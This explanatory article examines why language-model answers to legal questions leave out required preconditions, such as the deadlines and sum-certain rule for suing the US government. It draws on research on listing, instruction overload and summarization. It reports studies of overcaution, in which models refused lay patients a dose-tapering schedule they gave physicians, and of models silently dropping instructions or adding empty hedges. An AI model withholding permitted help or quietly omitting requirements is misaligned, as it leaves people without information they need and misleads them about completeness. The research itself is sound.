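# Omission of Required Legal Preconditions in Language-Model Answers: How It Arises and How It Is Measured

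## What a legal precondition is, and what it means to leave one out

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them legal questions that they might otherwise ask a lawyer, or not ask anyone. The answer is usually fluent, and every sentence in it may be accurate, but it may still leave out something the person's right depends on, such as a notice, a deadline, or an application to a government office that has to come before a lawsuit.

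A *precondition* is anything that the law requires to be true or done before a right, claim or permission is available. An *omission* occurs when an answer leaves out a precondition that it needed to state. The logic of this error is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which preconditions an answer needed to state.

### Rules as conditions joined by "and"

A legal rule typically attaches one result to several conditions at once. If A, B and C all hold, the person has the right R:

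A ∧ B ∧ C → R

The sign ∧ stands for "and", and the arrow for "then". Researchers who translate statutes into computer code work with this form. Lim, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, describe a small programming language in which each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, and they show how exceptions fit into it. Legal drafters often write that one rule applies "subject to" another. In one of their translations, Lim and colleagues rewrite the weaker rule by adding to its conditions the negation of the stronger rule's conditions. Take two rules from their invented traffic code: cars may drive at 130 km/h on highways, and at 90 km/h on workdays. If the highway rule is subject to the workday rule, it comes out as "if the vehicle is a car, and the road is a highway, and the day is not a workday, then the limit is 130". The exception has become one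 more item in the list:

A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬E → R

Here E is the exception and ¬ means "not". Dropping C leaves a rule that still covers every case the true rule covers, but also cases in which C fails. The shortened rule is too broad, and it misleads exactly the people for whom C fails. Dropping the exception has the same effect. Without the words about workdays, 130 km/h looks lawful on a Monday.

An answer can leave out a precondition without containing a false sentence. If the law requires A, B and C, then "you need A" and "you need B" are both true. The mistake is to infer that the list is complete, and someone who asked "can I sue?" has good reason to infer this, because they were asking what is enough to sue.

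### Five conditions on suing the US government

Suppose that a US Postal Service van, with a postal employee at the wheel, hits a pedestrian, who asks a chatbot whether a lawsuit is possible. In the United States the government is immune from suit unless it consents. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview for Congress by its research service, recount that before 1946 an injured person's only practical recourse was to ask Congress for a private law granting compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act of that year opened the courts to claims for wrongs such as negligent driving by federal employees, on conditions. Five of them are procedural:

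1. The injured person presents a written claim to the responsible federal agency.
2. The claim states a definite sum of money.
3. The claim reaches the agency within two years after it accrues, which usually means two years after the injury.
4. The agency denies the claim in writing, or six months pass without a final decision.
5. Once the agency has mailed a denial, the person sues within six months of the mailing date.

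No single provision contains all five. Section 2675(a) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code bars a suit until the claimant has presented the claim to the agency and the agency has finally denied it in writing, though the claimant may treat six months of agency silence as a denial. The two deadlines are in section 2401(b) of the same title, which bars a claim "unless" the claimant presents it within two years "or unless" the suit begins within six months of the denial. Read literally, this wording makes either deadline sufficient, but courts require both, as Contino and Kuersten explain. Even a word-for-word quotation of the statute can therefore leave a lay reader with one condition too few.

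The requirement to state a definite sum is even harder to find, because section 2675(b) only implies it by limiting the lawsuit to the amount of the earlier claim, with exceptions for newly discovered evidence and intervening facts. The explicit requirement of a "sum certain" is in a regulation, section 14.2 of the eCFR's *Administrative Claims Under Federal Tort Claims Act*. The same section requires an agency that receives a misdirected claim to forward it if it can identify the right agency, but the claim counts as presented only when the right agency receives it.

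With the five conditions in hand, consider this answer to the pedestrian:

> Yes, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when a federal employee injures them by careless driving on the job. You must first send a written claim to the Postal Service within two years of the accident. If the Postal Service denies it, you can sue in federal court.

Every sentence in the answer is a fair statement of the law, but the answer leaves out the definite-sum requirement and the six-month deadline for suing. Two court cases, neither involving a language model, show what can happen to people who miss those conditions, whoever is responsible for the omission.

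In *Encarnacion v. United States of America* (2024, reproduced on FindLaw), a federal court in New Jersey dismissed a case brought by a pedestrian allegedly hit by a postal truck on 7 February 2020. Her lawyers sent the Postal Service a written notice and a police report that same month, within the two-year deadline, but did not state how much she was claiming. The Postal Service replied that the letter was not a valid claim, explained what a "sum certain" was and warned that the deadline still applied, but she did not respond until it had passed. Her insurer had sent a letter about $10,000 in medical expenses, but this did not supply the missing amount because the insurer was seeking repayment for itself.

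The other claimant stated a sum and met the two-year limit. Nathaniel Broussard claimed $15,169.58 for damage to his truck after a collision with a mail vehicle in November 2019, and wrote "None so far" where the form asked about injuries. The Postal Service denied the claim on 26 March 2020. In December, now with a lawyer, he filed a second claim, for $2 million, over a back injury from the same collision, and he sued the following February. In *Broussard v. United States of America*, Judge Duncan (2022) held for a federal appeals court that the six-month limit for suing ran from the first denial and expired in September 2020. One of the three judges dissented, reasoning that the injury claim was separate from the property claim and therefore on time. A chatbot need not resolve such a dispute, but if its answer omits the six-month limit, the user has no reason to suspect that the dispute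 exists.

The sample answer also omits six months of silence, which the law accepts as an alternative to denial. When a law accepts either of two conditions, leaving one out makes the stated rule too narrow, and a reader might wait indefinitely for a denial letter that never comes. The same answer can also make the opposite error by leaving out a condition that the law requires in addition to others, which makes the rule look easier to satisfy than it is.

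### What suing too early costs

The order of the steps matters as much as their number. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McNeil v. United States* (1993), a prisoner without a lawyer alleged that the U.S. Public Health Service had injured him in experiments on inmates. He sued for $20 million on 6 March 1989 but did not submit a claim to the responsible department until 7 July. The department denied it two weeks later. He then sent the denial to the court and asked to proceed.

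The government first argued that McNeil had sued too late, treating the day he paid the filing fee in April 1990 as the filing date. The trial court used the earlier date instead and dismissed the suit because he had sued too early. McNeil argued, as a fallback, that his suit should count as "instituted" on the day of the denial, since little had happened in court before then. Justice Stevens, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that argument, holding that a claimant must finish with the agency before going to court and that a denial issued after the suit is filed does not fix the early filing.

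By then the period for a new suit had expired. It ended in January 1990, six months after the denial, and the government did not receive the complaint until July of that year. The Court left open whether McNeil's letter of August 1989 should have counted as a new suit, because that question was not before it. The amount of his claim also limited what he could recover. He had claimed $500,000 from the department, so even a properly timed suit could not have brought him the $20 million.

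Stevens conceded that people without lawyers may make fatal procedural errors, but thought the risk that a lawyer would misunderstand the requirement was "virtually nonexistent". In his view, rules of procedure are based on the assumption that lawyers normally conduct litigation, but this assumption fits poorly when someone's only adviser is a chatbot.

In 2015 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that both time limits are open to *equitable tolling*, which lets a court extend a deadline for reasons of fairness (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. June*). Tolling seldom helps, because the claimant has to show both diligence and an extraordinary obstacle, and Broussard could not point to such an obstacle. In the Department of Justice's *Journal of Federal Law and Practice* (2023), two government litigators argue that the 2015 decision did not change the duty to go to the agency first. They write from the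 defendant's side, but *McNeil* firmly supports their position on suits filed too early.

### Types of precondition

The pedestrian's claim must meet more than the five procedural conditions. The driver must have been negligent and must have been a federal employee on duty, not an independent contractor. The claim also must not fall under an exception. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions* section excludes, among other things, claims over lost mail and over officials' discretionary decisions, and FindLaw's *Exceptions* lists any claim that arises in a foreign country. Preconditions in general fall into six types, which the table illustrates with examples from the law on suits against the United States.

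| Type | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Element of the claim | The facts that make the defendant liable | A federal employee drove negligently while on duty |
| Threshold requirement | Whether this court or this law covers the dispute at all | The injured person sues in a federal district court, because state courts cannot hear the case |
| Time limit | When somebody has to act | Most civil suits against the United States have to begin within six years, but tort claims have shorter limits |
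| Notice or prior application | A step before the right can be used | The injured person presents a claim to the agency before suing |
| Formality | The form that a step has to take | A representative who signs the claim encloses proof of authority |
| Absence of an exception | Facts that would defeat an otherwise good claim | The injury did not happen in a foreign country |

The types overlap, since the two-year limit is a time limit on a prior application. Separating them is still useful because some are easier for the person asking to notice than others. Someone who describes a collision supplies most of the elements unprompted, such as that the van was on its round and the driver was looking at a phone, but is unlikely to realize from those events that a form must include a dollar figure.

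They also differ in what happens when a claimant neglects them. A *critical requirement* is a precondition whose neglect defeats the claim or loses the right, and all five procedural conditions qualify. A missed deadline is usually final, but some other failures can be corrected for a limited time. A claimant who forgot to name a sum can still send a proper claim within the two years, and one who sued too early can sue again after the denial if the six months have not run out.

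### Telling omission apart from other failures

If a chatbot tells the pedestrian that the time limit is three years, a checker can find the false statement by comparing it with the statute. When the chatbot omits a condition, there is no sentence to compare. But an omission becomes a false statement if the chatbot introduces the incomplete list with "all you have to do is". An invented condition, such as a duty to obtain a police report first, is also a false statement, and it makes the rule seem narrower than it is.

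Fabricated citations, which refer to court decisions that do not exist, are a better-known failure than omissions. Lou and Shin (2026) note in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that courts have begun to encounter them in filings by people without lawyers. Checking citations does not reveal an omission, because every authority an answer cites can be genuine even when the answer leaves out a deadline and the authority that imposes it.

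A refusal ("I can't help with legal questions") leaves the user without an answer, but it does not present an incomplete rule as complete. A generic disclaimer also leaves out the missing condition. "Consult a lawyer" is often sound advice, but it does not mention that a two-year period is already running, so a user may follow it too late. Consulting a lawyer also does not guarantee that the user will learn of the condition. The Fifth Circuit (2019) described a collision after which a succession of lawyers wrote to the Postal Service, and none of their letters stated a sum for the injuries. "Deadlines may apply" is more useful because it identifies the type of condition, but a reader cannot act on it without knowing the number of years and the event that starts the period.

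An omission, which is a gap in the answer, is most often confused with a *missing fact*, which is a fact that the legal result depends on but the user's question leaves out. If the pedestrian never gives the date of the accident, the date is a missing fact. Missing facts are common. Lou and Shin cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks in which missing material information was a recurring problem in filings by people without lawyers, and they argue that tests of legal AI mostly use questions that experts have already tidied.

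A missing fact does not excuse leaving out a precondition, and usually makes the precondition more important to state. If the question does not give the date of the accident, a chatbot can ask for it or explain that the claim has to reach the agency within two years of the accident. Either response tells the user that the date matters. The harmful response is to treat the accident as recent without saying so, which researchers test for by withholding facts on purpose. An answer can also omit a precondition when the question contains every relevant fact.

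A grader can detect an omission only by comparing the answer with an *answer key*, a list of the points that a complete answer to a particular question must contain. For the pedestrian's question, which involves a postal employee on duty in the United States, the five procedural conditions can serve as the key. A *rubric* is an answer key with rules for awarding credit. For example, a rule might specify whether "you must file a claim first" gets any credit when the answer does not add that the claim has to be in writing. The grader may be a lawyer or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and usually the rubric, and marks which points are present.

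### Two hard cases

Suppose the user writes, "I filed a claim with the Postal Service for $15,000 three months after the accident, and they mailed me a denial last week. Can I sue?" The question establishes the written claim, the sum, compliance with the two-year limit, and the denial. In the notation above, conditions known to be true drop out of the formula, leaving only the six-month deadline for suing. An answer that gives only this deadline omits none of the five conditions, although it would be better if it added that the lawsuit generally cannot ask for more than $15,000. Requiring the answer to repeat the other four would penalize a good answer for being short.

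However, the facts in the question must show that a precondition is met; the user's belief that it is met is not enough. A user who writes "I've already notified the Postal Service" may not have met the condition, since Encarnacion's lawyers had notified it too. Judge Stranch (2021), in *Copen v. United States*, describes a passenger who filed the government's standard form after a crash with a postal vehicle and reported injuries to herself and her father, but gave no dollar amount for them. A user in her position could truthfully say that she had filed the form. The answer would still need to state that the claim must name a sum for the injuries, because nothing in the question shows that it did.

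The opposite difficulty comes from conditions that almost never matter. The Federal Tort Claims Act has exceptions for claims arising from wartime combat, from the fiscal operations of the Treasury, and in foreign countries. Logically, each belongs in the formula as a "not", and Lim and colleagues observe that rules that spell out all their exceptions can become very complex. If a chatbot recited the whole list to someone knocked down in Ohio, the irrelevant text would make the two-year deadline hard to find. Leaving out the combat and foreign-country exceptions does not count as an omission here, because the facts already rule them out.

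The facts given leave other rare conditions open. For example, the driver of a van with postal markings might work for a contractor, and the pedestrian may have no way of telling. Rarity alone does not settle whether an answer should mention such a condition. A sensible test is whether the condition could realistically fail on those facts and whether the user would lose something by not knowing about it. By this test, an answer should mention the contractor possibility if contractors commonly carry mail in the area, because a claimant could spend months pursuing the wrong defendant. It should mention the rule that a representative must prove authority to sign when a parent is filing for a child, but not when an adult is filing alone.

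Competent lawyers will disagree about which preconditions an answer needed to state, and the measured amount of omission depends on which ones are chosen. The same answer can get very different results with a key of five points than with a key of fifteen. Test designers therefore have to decide what the answer needed to state before they read what a model wrote, or they will adjust the definition to fit the answers.

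## Why a model that knows a condition may not state it

A model that leaves the six-month deadline for suing out of its answer may still have learned it. If the pedestrian then asks, "Is there a time limit for suing after the Postal Service turns me down?", the same model may give the correct deadline. In this limited sense, a model knows a condition if it answers correctly when asked about it directly. A fair test also includes false conditions, such as a duty to obtain a police report, because otherwise a model that said yes to every proposed condition would pass.

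Some omissions occur because the model lacks knowledge of the condition, and the obvious remedy is to give it the statute. Researchers have offered four explanations for the rest. A model may be worse at writing out a complete list than at recognizing the items on it. One answer may have to meet too many requirements at once. Training may reward caution more than completeness, especially in answers to lay people. And the model may drop qualifiers when it condenses a text. The experiments behind these explanations used word puzzles, computer programs, business reports, medicine and science, so their application to legal answers is a prediction.

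### Listing and recognizing

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the question and the answer so far, and the software running the model picks one. One possible token is a marker that ends the answer. A model listing the conditions on suing the government might begin with the requirement to submit a written claim to the agency. Likely continuations include another condition, a remark about finding a lawyer, and the end of the answer.

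Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a particular list as a product:

p(e₁, …, eₖ | q) = p(e₁ | q) × p(e₂ | q, e₁) × … × p(eₖ | q, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × p(stop | q, e₁, …, eₖ)

Here q is the question, e₁ to eₖ are the items in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The last factor produces omissions. The procedure never compares the list with a full set of candidates, so the list ends when an ending is a likely continuation, whether or not something is missing. Small chances of stopping early also compound. To use invented numbers, if a model has a 10% chance of ending the list after each of the first four conditions, it reaches the fifth in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its answers.

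A yes-or-no question avoids these difficulties because the user has already identified the possible condition. If the user asks whether the claim must state a dollar amount, the model only has to judge whether that is required.

Chen and colleagues compared the two tasks by giving models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". In one task, the model listed every word that fit the rule. In the other, it judged the words one at a time. A program can work out the right answer, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. The F1 score combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the model listed. An answer that gives three of five legal conditions and nothing false would score 0.75.

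The researchers ran the main series on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models with openly available weights. A model's size is roughly its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. They also repeated the test with lists of numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime".

| Parameters | Listing words | Judging words | Listing numbers | Judging numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
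| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Larger models were better at both judging and listing, but they remained worse at listing. The results for numbers are more informative than the other half of the table. The larger models judged numbers almost perfectly but still made mistakes when listing them, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain those mistakes.

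Part of the gap comes from copying errors. When the smallest model listed words, 42% of the words it wrote were not on the list it had been given. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a form with a checkbox beside every word, so the model did not have to copy words or decide when to stop. Scores rose at all three model sizes tested but stayed 0.23 to 0.30 below the scores for judging. Rewording the request also narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

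The models did far better when they wrote the rule instead of listing the words that fit it. Chen and colleagues asked for a short program that accepts the right words and rejects the rest, then ran the program on the list. The F1 score was about 0.99, even for the 3-billion-parameter model that had scored 0.26 by listing. The rule was already in the prompt, so the model only had to restate it as code, and running the program applied it to each word.

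In a second design, models read a description of a programming task and wrote a set of tests that should accept every correct program and reject every faulty one. Models that judged individual programs at F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The tests rejected the others because they added requirements that the description never mentioned or specified the wrong output, so this design is weaker evidence about omission than the word and number lists. The legal counterpart is an answer key with an invented condition, which would cause a good answer to be marked incomplete.

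Rereading a list is a poor way to find what is missing from it, because a reviewer can find a missing item only by making the list again. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in finished lists, models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

*Reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, did help. It raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and shrank the gap between its listing and judging scores from 0.26 to 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was smaller and fell from 0.08 to 0.035. With reasoning, the models could go through the 15 words in turn and apply the rule to each. On the programming tests, which have no such rule, reasoning cut the gap for Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

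Legal preconditions look more like the second case. The five conditions on suing over the postal van come from two sections of a statute and a regulation. No short rule generates them, and the pedestrian doesn't supply a list of candidates to check. Reasoning should therefore help less with legal conditions than with double letters, unless something breaks the task into narrower questions. A checklist of types of condition, such as time limits, prior applications and required forms, might do this.

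If this explanation is right, a model that omits the definite-sum requirement from an open answer should usually confirm the requirement when someone asks about it, while rejecting invented ones. Researchers could test this with any legal answer key. A positive result would do little to help users, because they can ask about a condition only if they already suspect it exists.

### Many requirements in one answer

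A legal chatbot usually has to do more in an answer than state five conditions. Its operator may have told it to be brief, cite sources, use plain language, add a disclaimer and follow a fixed layout. A model that could state all five conditions if that were its only task might omit one when it also has to follow these instructions.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used a test called IFScale to measure how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions increases. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, and a program counted how many of those words appeared. Nearly every model scored above 90% with 10 words, but with 500 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 69%.

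The test distinguishes omitting a required word from altering it. If the instruction was to include "accountability", a report with no form of the word contained an omission, and a report with "accountable" contained what Jaroslawicz and colleagues call a modification. Omissions came to outnumber modifications as the list grew. GPT-4o made about half as many omissions as modifications with 50 required words, and 14 times as many with 500. For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio at 500 was almost 35 to 1. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, had lower ratios than most, but they also omitted more words than they altered at 500. Most of the reports stayed coherent throughout, so a reader could not have told from the writing that hundreds of required words were missing.

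These limits have since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from around May 2026 in which newer models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, had to build a list of 10,000 words to find a new limit. GPT-5.5 held 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750. Some failures also became visible to users, who could see that the answer was unfinished. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

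The number of requirements in a prompt still matters. Including a named word is one of the easiest requirements to meet. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested more varied ones, such as writing an exact number of sentences, putting words in alphabetical order or avoiding a certain letter, with one to 12 in each prompt. GPT-5.5 was again the best of 15 models, yet it met every requirement less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer.

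Vasileva found that models often narrowly missed a target, for instance by writing 48 words instead of 50, and that these near misses were most common for requirements a model had to keep track of throughout the text. Models were much better at including mandatory words, which they did 98% of the time when that was the only requirement and 80% across the whole test. Stating a legal condition resembles including a word, because a single sentence can do it, but giving the right time period and the event that starts it takes more precision.

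Failures were also nearly independent of one another, so the chance of meeting every requirement is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. If a model stated each of five conditions 95% of the time, independently, it would state all five in about 77% of its answers. Asking for a plan before the answer did not help the models Vasileva tested. Having them check and revise their work raised the limit by at most one requirement.

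Requirements can also interfere with one another. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to 20 instructions at a time, drawn at random from a set of 22 that a program could check. With one instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of this loss was unavoidable because some instructions contradicted each other, such as writing under 50 words and over 150. But about 12% of the compatible pairs also failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. The models gave no warning when they dropped an instruction.

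Length limits are the conflict most likely to affect legal answers. The postal claim's five procedural conditions do fit into 46 words:

> The agency must receive your written claim for a specific dollar amount within two years of the injury. You can sue once the agency denies the claim in writing or six months pass without a decision, but no later than six months after it mails a denial.

If an answer already uses 46 words of a 50-word limit, it has room for only four more. If the operator also requires a disclaimer, a citation and a sympathetic opening, the model has to leave something out.

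All these experiments put the requirements in the prompt. The pedestrian's question contains no instruction to mention a definite sum, so the model has to come up with that condition itself. The results therefore apply most directly to legal tools whose developers list the required points in the hidden instructions. For an ordinary question with five conditions, the number of requirements alone should cause few omissions in the newest models. It should matter more when a claim has dozens of conditions or when the operator adds many other demands. A simple test would be to add irrelevant formatting instructions to a legal question.

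### Training incentives and the person asking

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further by rewarding some answers and penalizing others. If graders penalize dangerous statements heavily but barely notice omissions, a model that is unsure does best by writing less. Such a model would learn to leave out information it has, especially when the person asking seems likely to misuse or misunderstand that information.

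In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) looked for this pattern in medicine. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in which safety training might discourage the clinically correct answer. In one, a patient taking a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days' supply left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, no appointment is available for six weeks, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient needs a schedule for reducing the dose, which a published handbook provides.

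Six models answered each scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 gave each response two scores, using a guide written by Gringras. *Commission harm*, from 0 to 3, measured what the response got dangerously wrong, and *omission harm*, from 0 to 4, measured what it failed to provide. Two physicians checked 100 of the scores.

| Model | Mean commission harm (0–3) | Mean omission harm (0–4) | Responses with omission harm of 2 or more |
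|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 15.9% |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 13.6% |

A grader who looked only for false or dangerous statements would rank GPT-5.2 first and miss that it left out more than most models. But these averages do not show a general trade-off between commission and omission harm. Gringras writes that Opus and GPT-5.2, the models with the least commission harm, withheld the most, yet Opus also has the lowest omission score in the table. Opus's ranking may be less reliable because it graded its own answers.

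The stronger evidence comes from 22 scenarios that Gringras rewrote as questions from a physician, with the same clinical facts. Opus refused all ten times when a patient asked for the alprazolam schedule, but gave a detailed plan all ten times when a psychiatrist asked. Across the five models that allowed a fair comparison, omission harm was 0.38 points higher for lay people than for physicians (0.65 for Opus). Three other models used as graders also scored the two versions differently.

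Before testing, Gringras marked which actions in each scenario were likely to conflict with safety training. Answers to lay people included 13.1 percentage points fewer of those actions, while the rate for the other actions did not change. In the alprazolam case, the marked actions included the schedule but not the warning against stopping suddenly.

Two models failed for other reasons. Llama 4 did badly regardless of who was asking, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge. A filter that runs after GPT-5.2 writes its answer removed a third of the responses to physicians and none of those to lay people, so Gringras excluded GPT-5.2 from the comparison.

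Gringras infers that training penalizes false statements more than silence. The study measured what the models wrote and did not examine how any developer rewarded answers. It used public descriptions to rank five models by how much safety training they appeared to have had, and predicted that the gap would be wider in models with more of it. The correlation was 0.10, which does not support the prediction, though five models are too few to rule it out.

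The same gap could have other causes. The two versions differed in wording and type of question as well as in who was asking. The patient asked for help, and the physician asked for an evidence-based protocol. Models also learn from texts in which doctors give each other doses but tell patients to make an appointment, and they could reproduce that difference even if training never penalized them for answering. In a small follow-up test, a lawyer, or a lay person who showed some knowledge of the subject, received about as much information as a physician. This complicates both explanations, because a medical title was evidently not necessary.

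For law, the explanation predicts that a pedestrian will get a less complete answer than a paralegal who describes the same accident. A test would change only the sentence that identifies the asker. The effect may be narrower than in medicine, because the rule that a claim must reach the agency within two years is public information, and stating it carries little obvious danger. Working out the last day for this person to file, or drafting the claim, looks more like legal advice. If the medical pattern carries over, the model should state the general rule but not apply it to the user's dates. Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, so the size of the effect there doesn't indicate how large it would be for ordinary questions.

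### Qualifiers lost in condensing

Most legal answers are abridged. When a writer removes a qualifier, the sentence usually remains grammatical and becomes easier to read. For example, "People who have presented a written claim may sue" becomes "people may sue", and nothing in the shorter sentence shows that a condition is missing.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific and medical texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: turning a finding about some patients into a statement about patients in general, restating one study's past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

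The share of texts with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the originals, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models changed least, with differences of −1 to 20 points. Each summary was compared with its original, so it counted as too broad if it made a wider claim, even if the evidence might have justified that claim. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of medical articles with expert summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

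When told to avoid inaccuracies, the models had almost twice the odds of drawing a broad conclusion as when simply asked for a summary. A general request for accuracy may fail because every sentence in an overbroad summary can seem accurate on its own.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also change how certain a claim sounds when they don't have to shorten it much. Five models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments were closer to the average human opinion than a typical individual's were. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, certainty changed in 44% to 75% of the sentences. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate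 them.

Explaining a statute to a lay person most resembles Belem and colleagues' task of simplifying radiology findings for patients. The rates for that task were lower, from 12.5% to 27%. In the medical texts, repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. When a chatbot summarizes a web page that summarizes a statute, the statute has already been reworded twice.

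Making a model's output less random is one possible remedy, but the two studies had conflicting results. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, where the software always takes the most probable token, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion. The studies measured different things on different models, and neither result justifies a recommendation for legal tools.

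In the newest evidence, some models add too many qualifications rather than too few. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-5.5 and later versions added qualifications that the material did not support, and GPT-6-astra added the most. In paragraphs analyzing results, it wrote 1.3 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. No model added them when asked only to polish the text, but GPT-6-astra still added most of them when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of reviewers.

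Whether a model tends to drop or add qualifiers depends on the request. An added qualification also may not supply the missing condition. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers and found that a careful reader would learn nothing new from most of the added qualifications. The legal equivalent is a generic disclaimer such as "other requirements may apply".

In law, a model will probably omit more conditions when asked for a short, simple explanation than when asked to check an explanation. Checking will probably produce generic warnings along with some real corrections. The published percentages do not apply to law because neither study counted lost conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change of tense as an overgeneralization, and replacing "may" with "is" changes certainty without removing any legal requirement.

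### What researchers have tested on legal material

None of the controlled experiments described above involved asking a model for the preconditions of a legal claim, so the explanations based on listing, load and the asker's identity rest on evidence from other fields. IFScale's closest connection to law is its vocabulary, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues took from the annual reports companies file with the US securities regulator.

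Of these possible causes, legal research has come closest to testing loss in condensing. Researchers have given models a statute and checked which conditions remained in the restatement. Because the model has the text, lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of any omission. The test does not establish that condensing is the cause, since restating a statute also involves listing several items and ending the answer at some point, and either could lead to omissions.

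## Dropped conditions when the statute is in front of the model

Suppose a model receives sections 2675(a) and 2401(b) along with the pedestrian's question, and its answer still omits the six-month deadline for suing. Because the model was given the deadline, a gap in its legal knowledge cannot explain the omission. Grading is also easier, because the grader can compare the answer with the text line by line instead of deciding what a model ought to know about the law.

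This reasoning applies only to the text the model received. The requirement to state a definite sum is not in those two provisions and is explicit only in a regulation. If the answer omits this requirement, the fault may lie with whoever chose the text.

Many studies of this kind ask the model for formal if-then rules instead of prose. A formal rule lists each condition separately, so a missing one is easier to see, and a computer can apply the rule to a case. Statutes scatter conditions over several clauses and change their effect with words such as "only" and "unless", so they are harder to turn into code than the word rules that Chen and colleagues used.

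### Rules for closing a complaint

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had eight models translate the complaint-handling rules in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into defeasible deontic logic. This is a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which one rule can override another. Each rule in the logic joins a list of preconditions to one conclusion. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, worked through short snippets of the Code, following step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

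The researchers first checked whether the rules for a snippet covered everything in it. They then checked each rule for valid syntax, correct meaning, the right choice between obligation and permission, appropriate preconditions, and sensible names. For preconditions, they looked for too many, too few or wrong conditions, which Horner and colleagues call a common problem.

One clause allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. A model translated it into four permissions, one for each route. All four were correct, but the translation omitted the word "only". Without a general rule against closing complaints, the translation does not stop a supplier from closing one at will. The researchers recorded this as a failure of completeness, so it does not appear under preconditions.

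Another translation included the prohibition but made it depend on the absence of all four routes. The researchers marked its preconditions as inappropriate because "there is a complaint" would have been enough, since the permissions already covered the exceptions. The rule left nothing out, so failing the precondition check does not show that a condition was missing.

The overall score does not distinguish between a rule that lacks a critical requirement and one that has a superfluous requirement. Each rule earns up to five points, one per check, and once it fails a check, the remaining checks count as failures too. Preconditions are the fourth check, so a rule that first fails there scores 3/5. Horner and colleagues report these combined scores and give no separate error rate for preconditions.

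The researchers compared the generated rules with 52 rules written by experts, counting how many had the same conclusion as an expert rule and how many also had the same conditions.

| Model | Same conclusion | Same conclusion and conditions | Conditions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44 | 36 | 8 (18%) |
| o4-mini | 39 | 30 | 9 (23%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 31 | 11 (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 32 | 10 (24%) |

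About a fifth to a quarter of the rules with the right conclusion had conditions that differed from those in the experts' version. Some of these had extra or wrong conditions, so the share with a dropped condition is probably smaller.

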